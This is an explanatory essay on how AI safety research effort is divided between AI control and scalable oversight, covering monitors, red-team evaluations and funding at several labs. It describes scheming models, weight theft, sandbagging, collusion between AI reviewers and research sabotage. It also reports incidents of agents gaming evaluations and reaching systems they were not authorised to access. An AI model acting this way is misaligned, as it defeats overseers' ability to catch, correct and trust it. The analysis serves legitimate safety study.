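# Dividing AI safety research effort between AI control and scalable oversight

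## The two research agendas and why they compete for effort

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems themselves may act against the intentions of the companies that built them. AI control and scalable oversight are two research agendas aimed at the second problem. Control, a young field that has grown quickly since 2023, tries to keep a system from causing a catastrophe even if the system is working against its developers. Scalable oversight tries to let people judge, and so train, systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Both agendas draw on the same researchers and money, and on the computing power and goodwill of the same few companies, so more for one often means less for the other.

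### Honest and dishonest employees

Alignment means making an AI system that does not try to cause harm. It is like hiring a bookkeeper who has no wish to steal.

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting the connections in a neural network, over millions of examples, until its outputs score well. They usually know little about the inner workings of the resulting system, so it is hard for them to tell what kind of system they have trained. Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), compares developers to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, based only on interviews and work trials. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, or schemers, who want the company for themselves. The child can't distinguish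 a competent schemer from a saint in time, because the schemer behaves exactly as a saint would until he has the job.

AI researchers use "scheming" to mean an AI system deliberately hiding its aims in order to gain power later. A sycophantic system is also misaligned and may lie to please people, but it has no such long-term plan. People disagree widely about how much scheming will result from training. Cotra reports that views on misalignment risk as a whole range from "essentially made up" to near-certain extinction, and that most people's arguments rely heavily on intuitions they find hard to articulate.

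AI control consists of measures meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an AI system is misaligned and tries to subvert them. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that gave the agenda much of its present form, compares this approach at length to corporate security. A company that takes security seriously assumes that any employee may be working against it and limits what such a person could get away with. In AXRP's *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, a podcast interview with two Redwood researchers, Shlegeris gives two reasons why people might be safe from deliberate harm by a model: the model does not try to cause harm, or it tries as hard as it can and fails. Alignment work aims for the first and control for the second.

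To test its safeguards, a developer assumes the model is a schemer and asks a red team, people who play the attacker, to find the best strategy such a model could follow. If the red team can't defeat the safeguards, that is some evidence that the model couldn't either. Redwood also counts it as a success when the safeguards catch a model attempting to subvert them, because a developer with proof of a plot has a strong reason to stop and to tell others. The developer doesn't have to establish the model's real goals for any of this.

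### The manager and the expert's report

Scalable oversight covers methods that let people, usually with AI help, judge work when it is too hard, or there is too much of it, for them to check alone. A manager with no engineering training faces roughly this problem when she receives an engineer's report on a bridge. She cannot redo the calculations, but she can pay a second engineer to look for errors in the report, break it into pieces small enough to follow, or ask the same question in several ways and see whether the answers agree. Many scalable oversight methods are versions of these approaches.

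The manager's judgement matters more in the AI case because it shapes the expert. Developers train models by rewarding the outputs that evaluators rate highly, so training also reinforces flaws that evaluators miss. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than his teacher. The student may learn to write answers that get high marks even when he knows they are flawed.

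The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted slightly. The term dates from 2016, when it referred to making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) recount in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focus instead on how to supervise systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Their example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. They ask whether a group of people with no clinical training could get it to give only appropriate advice, without ever consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

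Bowman and colleagues then ran an experiment of this type. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while they answered hard exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the time they had. With the assistant's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results count four people's answers on each task, so this is only a proof of concept, but it does show that researchers can study the problem before superhuman systems exist.

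Debate often comes up in arguments about priorities. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a weaker judge, and training rewards the one that wins. The method rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still recognise the honest side.

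Weak-to-strong generalization means training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's level. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models.

Burns and colleagues distinguish their work from scalable oversight because it relies on a model going beyond its supervision rather than on improving that supervision. Anthropic still classifies their method as scalable oversight. The broader usage is more useful for deciding where effort should go, since both kinds of work aim to train a model well on tasks that people cannot grade.

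### Using the first very capable systems to prepare for later ones

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Early transformative AI is a lower threshold, met by the first AI systems that can greatly reduce the risk from later ones, for instance by speeding up safety research. Redwood Research has in mind systems that might make research and development perhaps 30 times faster.

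Many safety plans use the second kind of system to get ready for the first. OpenAI set out a plan of this sort in July 2023. Its alignment techniques relied on people's ability to supervise AI, and people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the company proposed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and have it work on aligning superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), calls automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety, and notes that some AI companies already make it a focus of their safety work. (His next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is about the ways it can fail.)

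More powerful AI systems would do safety research faster than early ones, but Redwood uses a hypothetical example to show why the time saved may not justify the added danger. Suppose people would need 30 years to do research good enough to make all previous safety work obsolete, and three months to set up careful safeguards for an AI system. A system that speeds up research thirtyfold would finish the research in one year, for a total of a year and three months. A system that speeds it up 3,000-fold would finish in a few days, but people would still need the three months to prepare. The developer would save about a year by running a system that may be far more dangerous. The numbers are invented, but the argument holds for a fair range of other values.

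The approach depends on AI systems becoming useful enough to transform safety research before they become too capable for any practical safeguards to work. Redwood expects this order, but warns that a company building as fast as it can might go from the first stage to the second in less than a year.

Both agendas would have a role in such a plan. An AI system doing alignment research might be a schemer, and control is meant to stop it from doing catastrophic damage while it works. It might also produce research that its human colleagues cannot assess, and scalable oversight is meant to help them judge it. The situation is no longer entirely hypothetical. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that the model completes most of a task from a high-level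 request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

### What effort consists of, and who allocates it

The effort to be divided includes researchers and grant money. Anthropic's list of open problems includes many that it wants to see progress on but lacks the capacity to work on itself, and it published the list partly to persuade outsiders to take them up. The UK government's AI Security Institute has separate teams for control and alignment, and its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* also describes a fund that offers academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each. Philanthropic funders make similar choices about which outside groups to fund, and individual researchers choose what to work on for the next few years.

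Almost no one but AI developers can provide some other kinds of effort, such as computing power and access to unreleased models. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then one of the two leaders of OpenAI's plan, said the company had committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Redwood wants developers to run control evaluations on the models and safeguards they intend to use. Outsiders can only imitate these, so the AI Security Institute's priorities include test environments that mirror the code and infrastructure of the leading companies. Research on weak-to-strong generalization depends much less on such access because, as Burns and colleagues point out, it can use any pair of a weaker and a stronger model.

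The attention of a developer's leadership is harder to measure than other resources and may be the scarcest, because a company can have only a few core priorities. Redwood says that good control evaluations require strong buy-in from the developer, and that a company that wants control will have to make it one of those priorities.

These resources are not fully interchangeable. A theorist who proves results about debate and a security engineer who hardens a company's servers may not be much use in each other's work. So the two agendas probably compete least for specialists and most for generalist machine learning researchers, computing power and staff time inside the developers, because both can use them.

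Control seems to be ahead of scalable oversight in practical use. Bodkin and colleagues find no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production, while developers and researchers are applying control techniques to AI agents at work. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies do not publish everything they do in training. Control also remains unproven. Bodkin and colleagues report that nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that rests on control.

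### The question

Hardly anyone proposes dropping either agenda entirely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach as two lines of defence. "Amplified oversight", its name for scalable oversight, helps train an aligned model, and control limits the damage if that training fails. Redwood, the strongest advocate of control, claims that control deserves investment "to an extent at least similar to alignment", but agrees that developers will eventually need methods that work on more powerful systems.

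The question is where one more researcher, grant or block of computing time would reduce risk the most, given what control and scalable oversight already receive. Someone who thinks scalable oversight is more important could still assign the next researcher to control, if work there is more neglected or produces results sooner.

Redwood observes that a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if alignment and control both fail, so the risk from schemers is the chance that alignment fails multiplied by the chance that control then fails too. Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 50 per cent and 20 per cent, which makes the risk 10 per cent. If a year of alignment work cuts the first to 40 per cent, the risk falls to 8 per cent. If a year of control work instead cuts the second to 15 per cent, the risk falls to 7.5 per cent. Control work reduces the risk more in this example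 because it cuts the chance of control failing by a quarter, while alignment work cuts the chance of alignment failing by only a fifth. Nobody knows the real probabilities. The calculation also leaves out every failure that doesn't involve scheming, including low-stakes errors, which developers can find and train away because no single one is irreversible.

The calculation is about alignment, and scalable oversight is only one part of alignment research. The AI Security Institute lists it as one of three problems that alignment methods must solve together. The other two are keeping errors left over from training from lining up in a way that subverts people's intentions once the system is in use, and getting AI systems to perform at their best when they assist human supervisors. Someone who concludes that control will fail against superintelligence therefore has a reason to fund alignment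 research, but that doesn't yet justify funding debate ahead of, say, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

The two agendas also overlap. Redwood treats checking whether an AI system's actions are subtly dangerous as a scalable oversight problem within control. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, describes its subject in the language of control, as a trusted judge overseeing an untrusted model. A grant for better oversight methods may serve both agendas if the methods still work on a model that is trying to defeat them.

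## Which failures each agenda addresses

The overlap between control and scalable oversight depends a good deal on how much damage a single mistake can do. When no single mistake matters much, a developer can find mistakes afterwards and train them away, and the hard part is recognising them. Recognising a mistake afterwards doesn't help if that mistake can be fatal.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

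In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". People care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. This condition is demanding because it requires, for example, that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. In a high-stakes setting, a single action can do irreversible harm.

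In a low-stakes setting, feedback only needs to be good on average, because developers can train the system on the decisions that come up and don't have to anticipate the tricky ones. When circumstances change, the system does badly until it is trained on the new data. Each error does little harm, so the total harm during this period is also small.

Christiano also gives a more formal version, for an AI that makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most value that any single decision can lose, compared with the best alternative, if the AI behaves well from then on. Let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can train on the results. Then ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before it is retrained. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. With 100 times as many decisions, this limit is only 10 times as large, so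 the permitted average loss per decision falls to a tenth. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total value at stake, and a system could stay within the limit and still lose everything.

If developers could score every decision perfectly, standard training methods would provably meet this goal for simple models. No such proof exists for neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold, and in 2021 he knew of no experiments that clearly showed otherwise. If he is right, the main difficulty is scoring decisions accurately, and scalable oversight is largely an attempt to solve that problem.

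Total harm can be large even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of small steps. If people could not understand the steps, the situation could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", without a sudden takeover.

### A review of one million actions

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are flawed. Reviewers who check a random 1 per cent, or 10,000 actions, can expect to find about 10 of the flaws, and their chance of finding none is about 1 in 23,000. Ten examples are enough to reveal a problem, estimate roughly how often it happens, and correct the training. The reviewers never see the other 990 flaws, but in a low-stakes setting those do little harm.

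Now suppose exactly one of the million actions is irreversible, such as the agent copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) to an outside server. The same review has a 1 per cent chance of including it. To raise that to 90 per cent, the reviewers would have to check 900,000 actions before the agent carried them out.

Reviewers have only a 1 per cent chance of seeing the irreversible action because they check only 1 per cent of actions, so better judgement would not help. Redwood Research therefore wants a fast, cheap automated monitor to check actions and refer the suspicious ones for more expensive review before the agent continues. If the monitor placed the irreversible action among the most suspicious 1 per cent half of the time, the same 10,000 reviews would have a 50 per cent chance of including it. Developers can also restrict the agent's access so that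 fewer of its actions are irreversible. If thousands of copies of an agent misbehave at once, a random sample will probably include some of them, but the reviewers may finish too late to stop them.

All this assumes that reviewers recognise a flaw when they see one. If they recognise no flaws, they could check all million actions and correct nothing. Scalable oversight is meant to address this failure.

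Many dangerous plans would need more than one bad action but far fewer than a thousand. Say that a plan takes ten. Reviewers see each of them with a probability of one in five, and recognise what they see one time in four. If these chances are independent, they have about a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one. If they recognised every bad action they saw, the figure would be 89 per cent. If they saw all ten but recognised them no more often than before, it would be 94 per cent. In the middle of the range, then, work on either agenda could buy a similar amount of safety. (The independence is generous. A model that can hide one bad action from a reviewer can probably hide the next one in the same way, so looking at more actions would help less than the 94 per cent suggests.)

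### Three related distinctions

People often run the difference in stakes together with three other distinctions, and the priorities debate is easier to follow if they stay apart.

Average case and worst case are ways of measuring a system, while stakes are a property of the setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) describes low-stakes alignment as alignment averaged over many actions, and high-stakes alignment as also covering a small number of worst-case actions. Scalable oversight experiments tend to report averages, such as how many more exam questions people answer correctly with an assistant's help. Control evaluations look for the most damaging thing a model could get away with, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists control's target case as "worst-case". The division isn't strict, since Redwood's list of control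 techniques includes oversight designed for cases where one failure would be catastrophic even if average performance were good.

An honest model makes mistakes regardless of who is checking, whereas a scheming model saves its bad actions for deployment. Random checks during deployment remove much of that advantage because the model cannot know which actions people will review, but it can still choose the kinds of flaw that reviewers tend to miss. Feedback good enough to correct honest mistakes may therefore be much too weak against a scheming model.

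Some evidence suggests that honest error deserves more of the attention. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits models' errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part, and finds that errors become less consistent as models reason and act for longer. More intelligent models were not reliably more consistent. The paper concludes that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks will probably not serve any stable goal, and it recommends more work on preventing unpredictable accidents. This is a reason to doubt that most failures will be schemes. It is weaker evidence against control, which is meant for the rare system that has a stable goal and a reason to hide it in tests. Accidents can also be serious, since an agent can wipe a database by mistake. Control measures such as restricted access would help there, although Redwood expects developers to have easier ways to handle misalignment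 that doesn't involve scheming.

Hebbar (2025), in Redwood Research's *How can we solve diffuse threats*, also distinguishes between concentrated and diffuse threats. In a concentrated threat, an AI system causes a catastrophe with a few highly incriminating actions. A diffuse threat requires many bad actions, each of which is only weak evidence of bad intent when someone investigates it. Anthropic gives the theft of a model's own weights as an example of a concentrated threat, and research sabotage and sandbagging (strategically underperforming on a task) as examples of diffuse threats.

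Harm spread across many small acts can still be high-stakes. If an AI commits a thousand small acts of sabotage in one afternoon, a developer who retrains once a month will be too late for all of them. Even when there is time to retrain, someone has to notice the harm first. *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a dialogue between Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and a critic of control, includes an exchange on this problem. The critic worries that scheming systems in daily contact with a company's staff would try to make their thinking about alignment worse. Greenblatt calls this a serious concern but thinks AI systems would find it hard to do consistently without developers training it away. The critic answers that even a system without much intelligence could divide a large organisation by appealing to strong feelings, for instance about a model's privacy or dignity. Greenblatt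 would regularly test employees with AI outputs that they ought to report. His confidence that training would remove the behaviour is close to Christiano's low-stakes argument, and it holds only as long as somebody can tell that the staff's thinking is getting worse.

The easiest failures to assign are slop (AI work that looks right to its reviewers but is wrong, with no intent to deceive), which is mainly a matter for scalable oversight, and the theft of weights, which is mainly a matter for control. Other failures are harder to assign because intent doesn't determine how often a failure happens or how much harm it does. For example, an honest mistake can be irreversible, and a scheming AI can cause harm gradually through many small acts.

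### Cases near the boundary

When an AI reviewer reads code that no person can follow and reports that the code is safe, deciding whether to believe the report is a scalable oversight problem. If the reviewer may be helping the model that wrote the code, it is also a control problem, and Redwood notes that oversight methods would then have to withstand collusion.

The two agendas may also fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists conditions that could defeat many safety techniques at once. One is that judging a task is about as hard as doing it, which would undermine methods that depend on feedback. Another is collusion between AI systems, which would undermine methods that use some systems to watch others. Redwood accepts that control will probably fail if a team of people cannot understand a model's actions even with months of work and good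 tools, at least in dangerous areas such as hacking. A developer can still decline to use its strongest model for such work, or require an approach that people can understand more easily, and accept worse results. One of Redwood's main uncertainties is whether early transformative AI will stay below this level of incomprehensibility.

Failures are harder to assign to one agenda when an AI system weakens safety research slightly in hundreds of places. The system might choose a poor baseline in one experiment, leave a small bug in another and word a conclusion a little too strongly in a third. Hebbar places research sabotage along much of the range from concentrated to spread-out harm, because there are so many ways to derail research. Control researchers treat deliberate sabotage as their problem, but catching a model in the act is much less useful when each act looks like ordinary carelessness.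 Scalable oversight is relevant whether or not the harm is intended because, as Anthropic points out, many research tasks are difficult to grade and require strong intuition.

A low error rate offers some protection against both versions. Suppose it takes 300 flaws to ruin a project that involves 10,000 decisions. A system with an error rate of 1 per cent makes about 100 flaws, too few to ruin the project even if all of them are deliberate. Over five connected projects, though, it makes about 500. Buhl and colleagues rely on this kind of limit to argue that a research agent is safe, but they acknowledge that it works only if the agent cannot coordinate across runs. They also concede that their checks might miss statements that are true but subtly misleading, and errors that are harmless individually but very harmful together. For example, two pieces of code can each pass review and still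 create a security hole because they are based on conflicting assumptions. The deliberate version remains mostly hypothetical. Current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, according to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026).

A model that games its score without any wider aims looks like an easy case for scalable oversight. The score was a poor measure of what people wanted, so developers should improve the measure and retrain. The behaviour is common. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. Cheating that stays inside a test is low-stakes, and there are plenty of examples to learn from.

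An AI's efforts to score well on a test can lead it to act outside the test. In August 2026, Redwood and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a joint report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored. If so, they broke into another company's systems without any plan to gain power. Better scoring might have removed that motive, and control measures might have stopped the break-in whatever the motive was. A developer who uses control measures only on AIs proven to be scheming would lack that protection in such an incident.

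A superhuman plan whose effects appear years later is the hardest of these cases for both agendas. For example, an AI system might propose a reorganisation of a country's power grid or a training method for its own successor. Christiano acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that nobody gets feedback on for years. He therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what it is possible to know at the time, rather than do equally well every time. The delay k in his formula is very long in this case, and a developer who waits a year for each result gets only ten rounds of correction in a decade.

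Somebody therefore has to judge the plan on its arguments rather than its results, which debate and similar methods try to make possible. The case therefore falls under scalable oversight, but there is no evidence yet that those methods work on plans of this kind. Control can buy time by letting people refuse the plan or carry it out in small, reversible steps. But people still would not know whether the plan is good, and some plans cannot be divided into reversible steps. Buhl and colleagues themselves say that the low-stakes assumption probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

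### Failure types and agendas

The table assigns failures by what each agenda's methods could do if they worked well.

| Failure | Scalable oversight | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent honest errors that people cannot spot unaided | Main remit: better feedback lets developers train the errors away | Little to add |
| A single irreversible mistake, made honestly | Helps only if review comes before the action | Restricted access and monitoring help, though simpler safeguards may be enough |
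| A single irreversible act, made deliberately | Helps reviewers judge the actions that a monitor flags | Main remit |
| Deliberate harm spread over many small acts | Needed to recognise the flaws at all | Within its remit, but each act is weak evidence of intent |
| Score-gaming without wider aims | Main remit: corrects the measure that rewards it | Limits the damage if the behaviour leaves the test |
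| AI-reviewed code that no person can follow | Within its remit, but fails if judging the code is as hard as writing it | Can restrict or replace the code; monitoring fails if the systems collude |
| A superhuman plan whose effects appear years later | Within its remit, but without evidence so far | Can refuse or slow the plan, but cannot tell whether it is good |

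## How attention moved toward control after 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a plan for aligning superintelligence that relied on scalable oversight. Redwood Research had not yet published its first paper on control. By November 2026, OpenAI was saying publicly that it relied heavily on security and on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) because it could not yet rely fully on alignment. In between, control gained research teams, test environments and a yearly conference. It is harder to establish what scalable oversight lost over the same period.

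### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, a deadline Leike told AXRP was mid-2027. It planned to align the first automated researcher by developing a scalable training method, checking the resulting model, and then stress-testing the whole process.

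The team planned to base its training method on scalable oversight and on research into how models generalize from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise. For its checks, it wanted to automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the network. It would stress-test its techniques by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

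The stress test resembles a control evaluation, but it was meant to show whether OpenAI would notice a misaligned model, while a control evaluation measures whether such a model could do serious damage before anyone stopped it. The plan had no step for a model that passed every check but was still misaligned. OpenAI said that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially", and admitted in a footnote that some of its assumptions might fail later, including that models cannot detect and undermine their supervision during training. Control researchers start by supposing that this assumption has already failed.

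OpenAI promised safety research 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That is a fixed amount, so the promise was less generous than it sounds. If the company had 100 units at the time (an invented figure), the research would get 20. Once the company had 1,000 units, those 20 would be 2 per cent of the total, even if OpenAI kept its promise in full.

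The team lasted about ten months. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to shipping new products, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In its 2025 review of the field, Arb Research found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI apart from one researcher's personal views.

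Control did not take the Superalignment team's place at OpenAI. Arb Research's review lists safety teams there called Alignment and Safety Oversight, among others, but none named after control. Team names are a rough guide to what people work on, though. The same review quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to assign anyone to anything, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Some of Superalignment's research may therefore have continued at OpenAI under other names, but some certainly left, since Leike now leads a team at Anthropic.

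### Redwood Research

Redwood's earlier work was on adversarial training and interpretability. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs. Both aim for a model that people have good reason to trust, so they are closer to alignment than to control.

In December 2023 Redwood Research published *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, which later earned a talk at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Redwood's own summary of its programme, *AI Control*, describes the paper as a study of techniques that use weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger, untrusted ones. In January 2024 Redwood argued that developers should make sure powerful AIs are under control whether or not they believe the AIs are aligned.

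Much of control's appeal to Redwood is that developers can measure a model's ability to subvert safeguards without knowing how likely it is to try. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 chances to sabotage its work and it takes none of them. They can be 95 per cent confident that it sabotages less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, but only if it cannot tell the tests from real work. Otherwise the result is very weak evidence, because a schemer would also have passed all 1,000 tests. Adversarial training has a similar weakness. When testers stop finding inputs that make a model fail, either few such inputs remain or the testers are not good enough to find them. A control evaluation avoids the question of motive, and although its result is only as good as the red team, developers can at least improve the red team.

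Redwood Research thinks this advantage is growing. As models get better at strategic reasoning and recognising evaluations, developers will find it harder to verify that a model is trustworthy, so limiting the harm an untrustworthy one could do will become more important.

That argument creates difficulties for control too. If developers can no longer verify that new models are trustworthy, they will have to keep using older, weaker ones as overseers, and the gap between the overseer and the system it watches will widen. Helping a weak overseer judge a stronger system is a scalable oversight problem, so Redwood's reason for working on control is also a reason for somebody to work on scalable oversight.

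Redwood has since tested control in a wider range of settings, including BashArena, BashBench and LinuxArena, named after the command line and operating system that software agents often use. It also runs ControlConf, an annual conference on control. Shared test environments and a regular conference make it easier for newcomers to join, because they can work on problems that others have already defined. This may have drawn people to control who never compared it with scalable oversight.

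Control has spread well beyond Redwood, the non-profit that introduced the agenda in 2023. Arb Research's review of 2025 lists 22 outputs and names five organisations where people work on control, which are Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviewers warn that they are not specialists in most of what they cover, spent only about two hours on each entry, and used only public information.

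### Anthropic

In January 2025, Anthropic's alignment science team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which includes both control and scalable oversight. The list is for outside researchers, so it is evidence of what Anthropic considered worth doing but not of how the company divided its own staff.

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had a team for each agenda. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, including Scalable Alignment under Leike and Control under Ethan Perez. Google DeepMind divided the work similarly, between an amplified oversight team and a loss-of-control group that handles both control and alignment evaluations. Both companies therefore added control work while keeping a team for scalable oversight.

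The size of those teams would matter more than their number, but size could also mislead. The Decoder reports that Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, joined Anthropic's alignment team and would report to Leike. She had spent the previous year leading research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress. If she continues with that subject, Leike will have more staff but no additional researcher working on scalable oversight.

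Most of the Anthropic research that Arb Research lists for 2025 belongs to neither control nor scalable oversight. Several projects are interpretability work, and others test how models behave under pressure or provide tools for auditing them. SHADE-Arena, which measures how well agents can sabotage a task and how well monitors catch them, is clearly a control project. So the two agendas competed with a good deal of other safety research at Anthropic, as well as with each other.

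In 2026 Anthropic began to organise its public commitments under broader headings. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has four areas: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Neither control nor scalable oversight has its own area. Control measures would fall partly under security, which covers theft, sabotage and manipulation of Anthropic's models, and partly under safeguards, which covers dangerous use of the models by customers and within the company. Scalable oversight would fall under alignment, which Anthropic defines as ensuring that the models do not cause harm autonomously and that they follow its constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave.

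Anthropic adds that many of the roadmap's goals need large efforts coordinated across departments. Containment probably needs this more than research on debate does. A small research team can test a new debate method by itself, but it can't restrict access to model weights without changing how colleagues elsewhere do their jobs. Progress on containment may therefore take much more of a company's time than one would guess from the size of its control team.

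In summer 2026, Claude models reached real computer systems without authorisation during tests, and these incidents increased the pressure for containment. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it was analysing them in depth. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company also began requiring outside evaluators to keep unreleased models with reduced safeguards off the internet by default. Internally, it cut back standing access to model weights and customer data and expanded its monitoring.

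eSecurity Planet also reports that about 150 product engineers had moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, during an earlier companywide push. It would be a mistake to count them as 150 people gained for control. Privacy and reliability are mostly different problems, and ordinary security work is aimed largely at human intruders, although a model trying to steal its own weights would meet some of the same barriers. The engineers also came from product work, so the move took nobody away from scalable oversight.

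A larger transfer of staff followed in the autumn. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

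These people came mostly from work on making models more capable or on running them, so the safety effort as a whole grew. How the growth divides between the two agendas is unclear, because the announced figure covers all four areas together. Perhaps 10 of the 100 went to alignment, or perhaps 60, and some of those might be working on interpretability or improving training data. Anthropic's other measures suggest that containment and alignment both gained. Mathur mentions highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, as well as better reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data for alignment. Before using a significant algorithmic advance in training, the company also assesses whether it would make its models less safe or harder to monitor.

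The pace of development affects how much the extra staff can achieve. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double the pace, a safety team has half as much time to prepare for each step in capability. To do the same amount of work in that time, it would have to double in size or get as much help from AI as the other teams do. Scalable oversight could therefore gain staff and still fall further behind the models it is meant to help people judge.

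Anthropic's chief executive also wants the law to require some of this work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. As Mathur describes the framework, a developer would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. A company might meet the security requirement with engineering it already understands, but to assess alignment it would need evidence about models whose work its staff may be unable to judge, which would increase demand for scalable oversight.

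### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute first became known for testing what AI models can do. It then decided to conduct and fund more research on reducing the risks it was measuring, because it saw the gap between capabilities and safeguards growing quickly. It recruited for a team working on misuse of AI, and for control and alignment teams working on the risk of developers losing control of it.

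Scalable oversight is part of the alignment team's work. The institute has separate alignment and control teams partly because of timing. It currently believes that control methods do not reliably scale past a certain level of capability, where auditing becomes too hard for humans without further scientific progress. It therefore considers alignment work important for later systems, while the control team prepares for agents closer to deployment.

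The priorities of the AI Security Institute's control team include building red-team models that behave more like real misaligned ones, developing safeguards for more autonomous agents, and studying how accurately people can audit suspicious behaviour under time pressure. A scalable oversight researcher could run much the same auditing experiment. If the institute paid for it from the control budget, funding totals would show more money for control, although both agendas would use the answer.

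The alignment team instead tries to divide alignment into well-defined problems and get academics and companies to work on them. Its main result so far is an international grant fund launched in 2025. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The average grant was roughly £450,000, more than twice the largest available from the institute's Challenge Fund.

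Governments, companies and philanthropic funders all contribute to the fund. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Recipients can also get advice from the institute's alignment team and cloud computing on a scale that academics rarely have. Such expertise and computing power are otherwise concentrated in the large companies, but the fund does not provide access to those companies' unreleased models.

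The total doesn't show how the money was divided between the agendas, and the UK AI Security Institute's overview of the fund gives no breakdown. The fund is called the Alignment Project and the alignment team supports its projects, but its stated aim includes AI systems that "remain under human control", and Arb Research lists it among the outputs of control research. Even a grant that is plainly for alignment may have nothing to do with scalable oversight, since the institute also counts interpretability and several other problems as alignment. Scalable oversight would have received about £9 million if it got a third of the money, or £2.7 million if it got a tenth.

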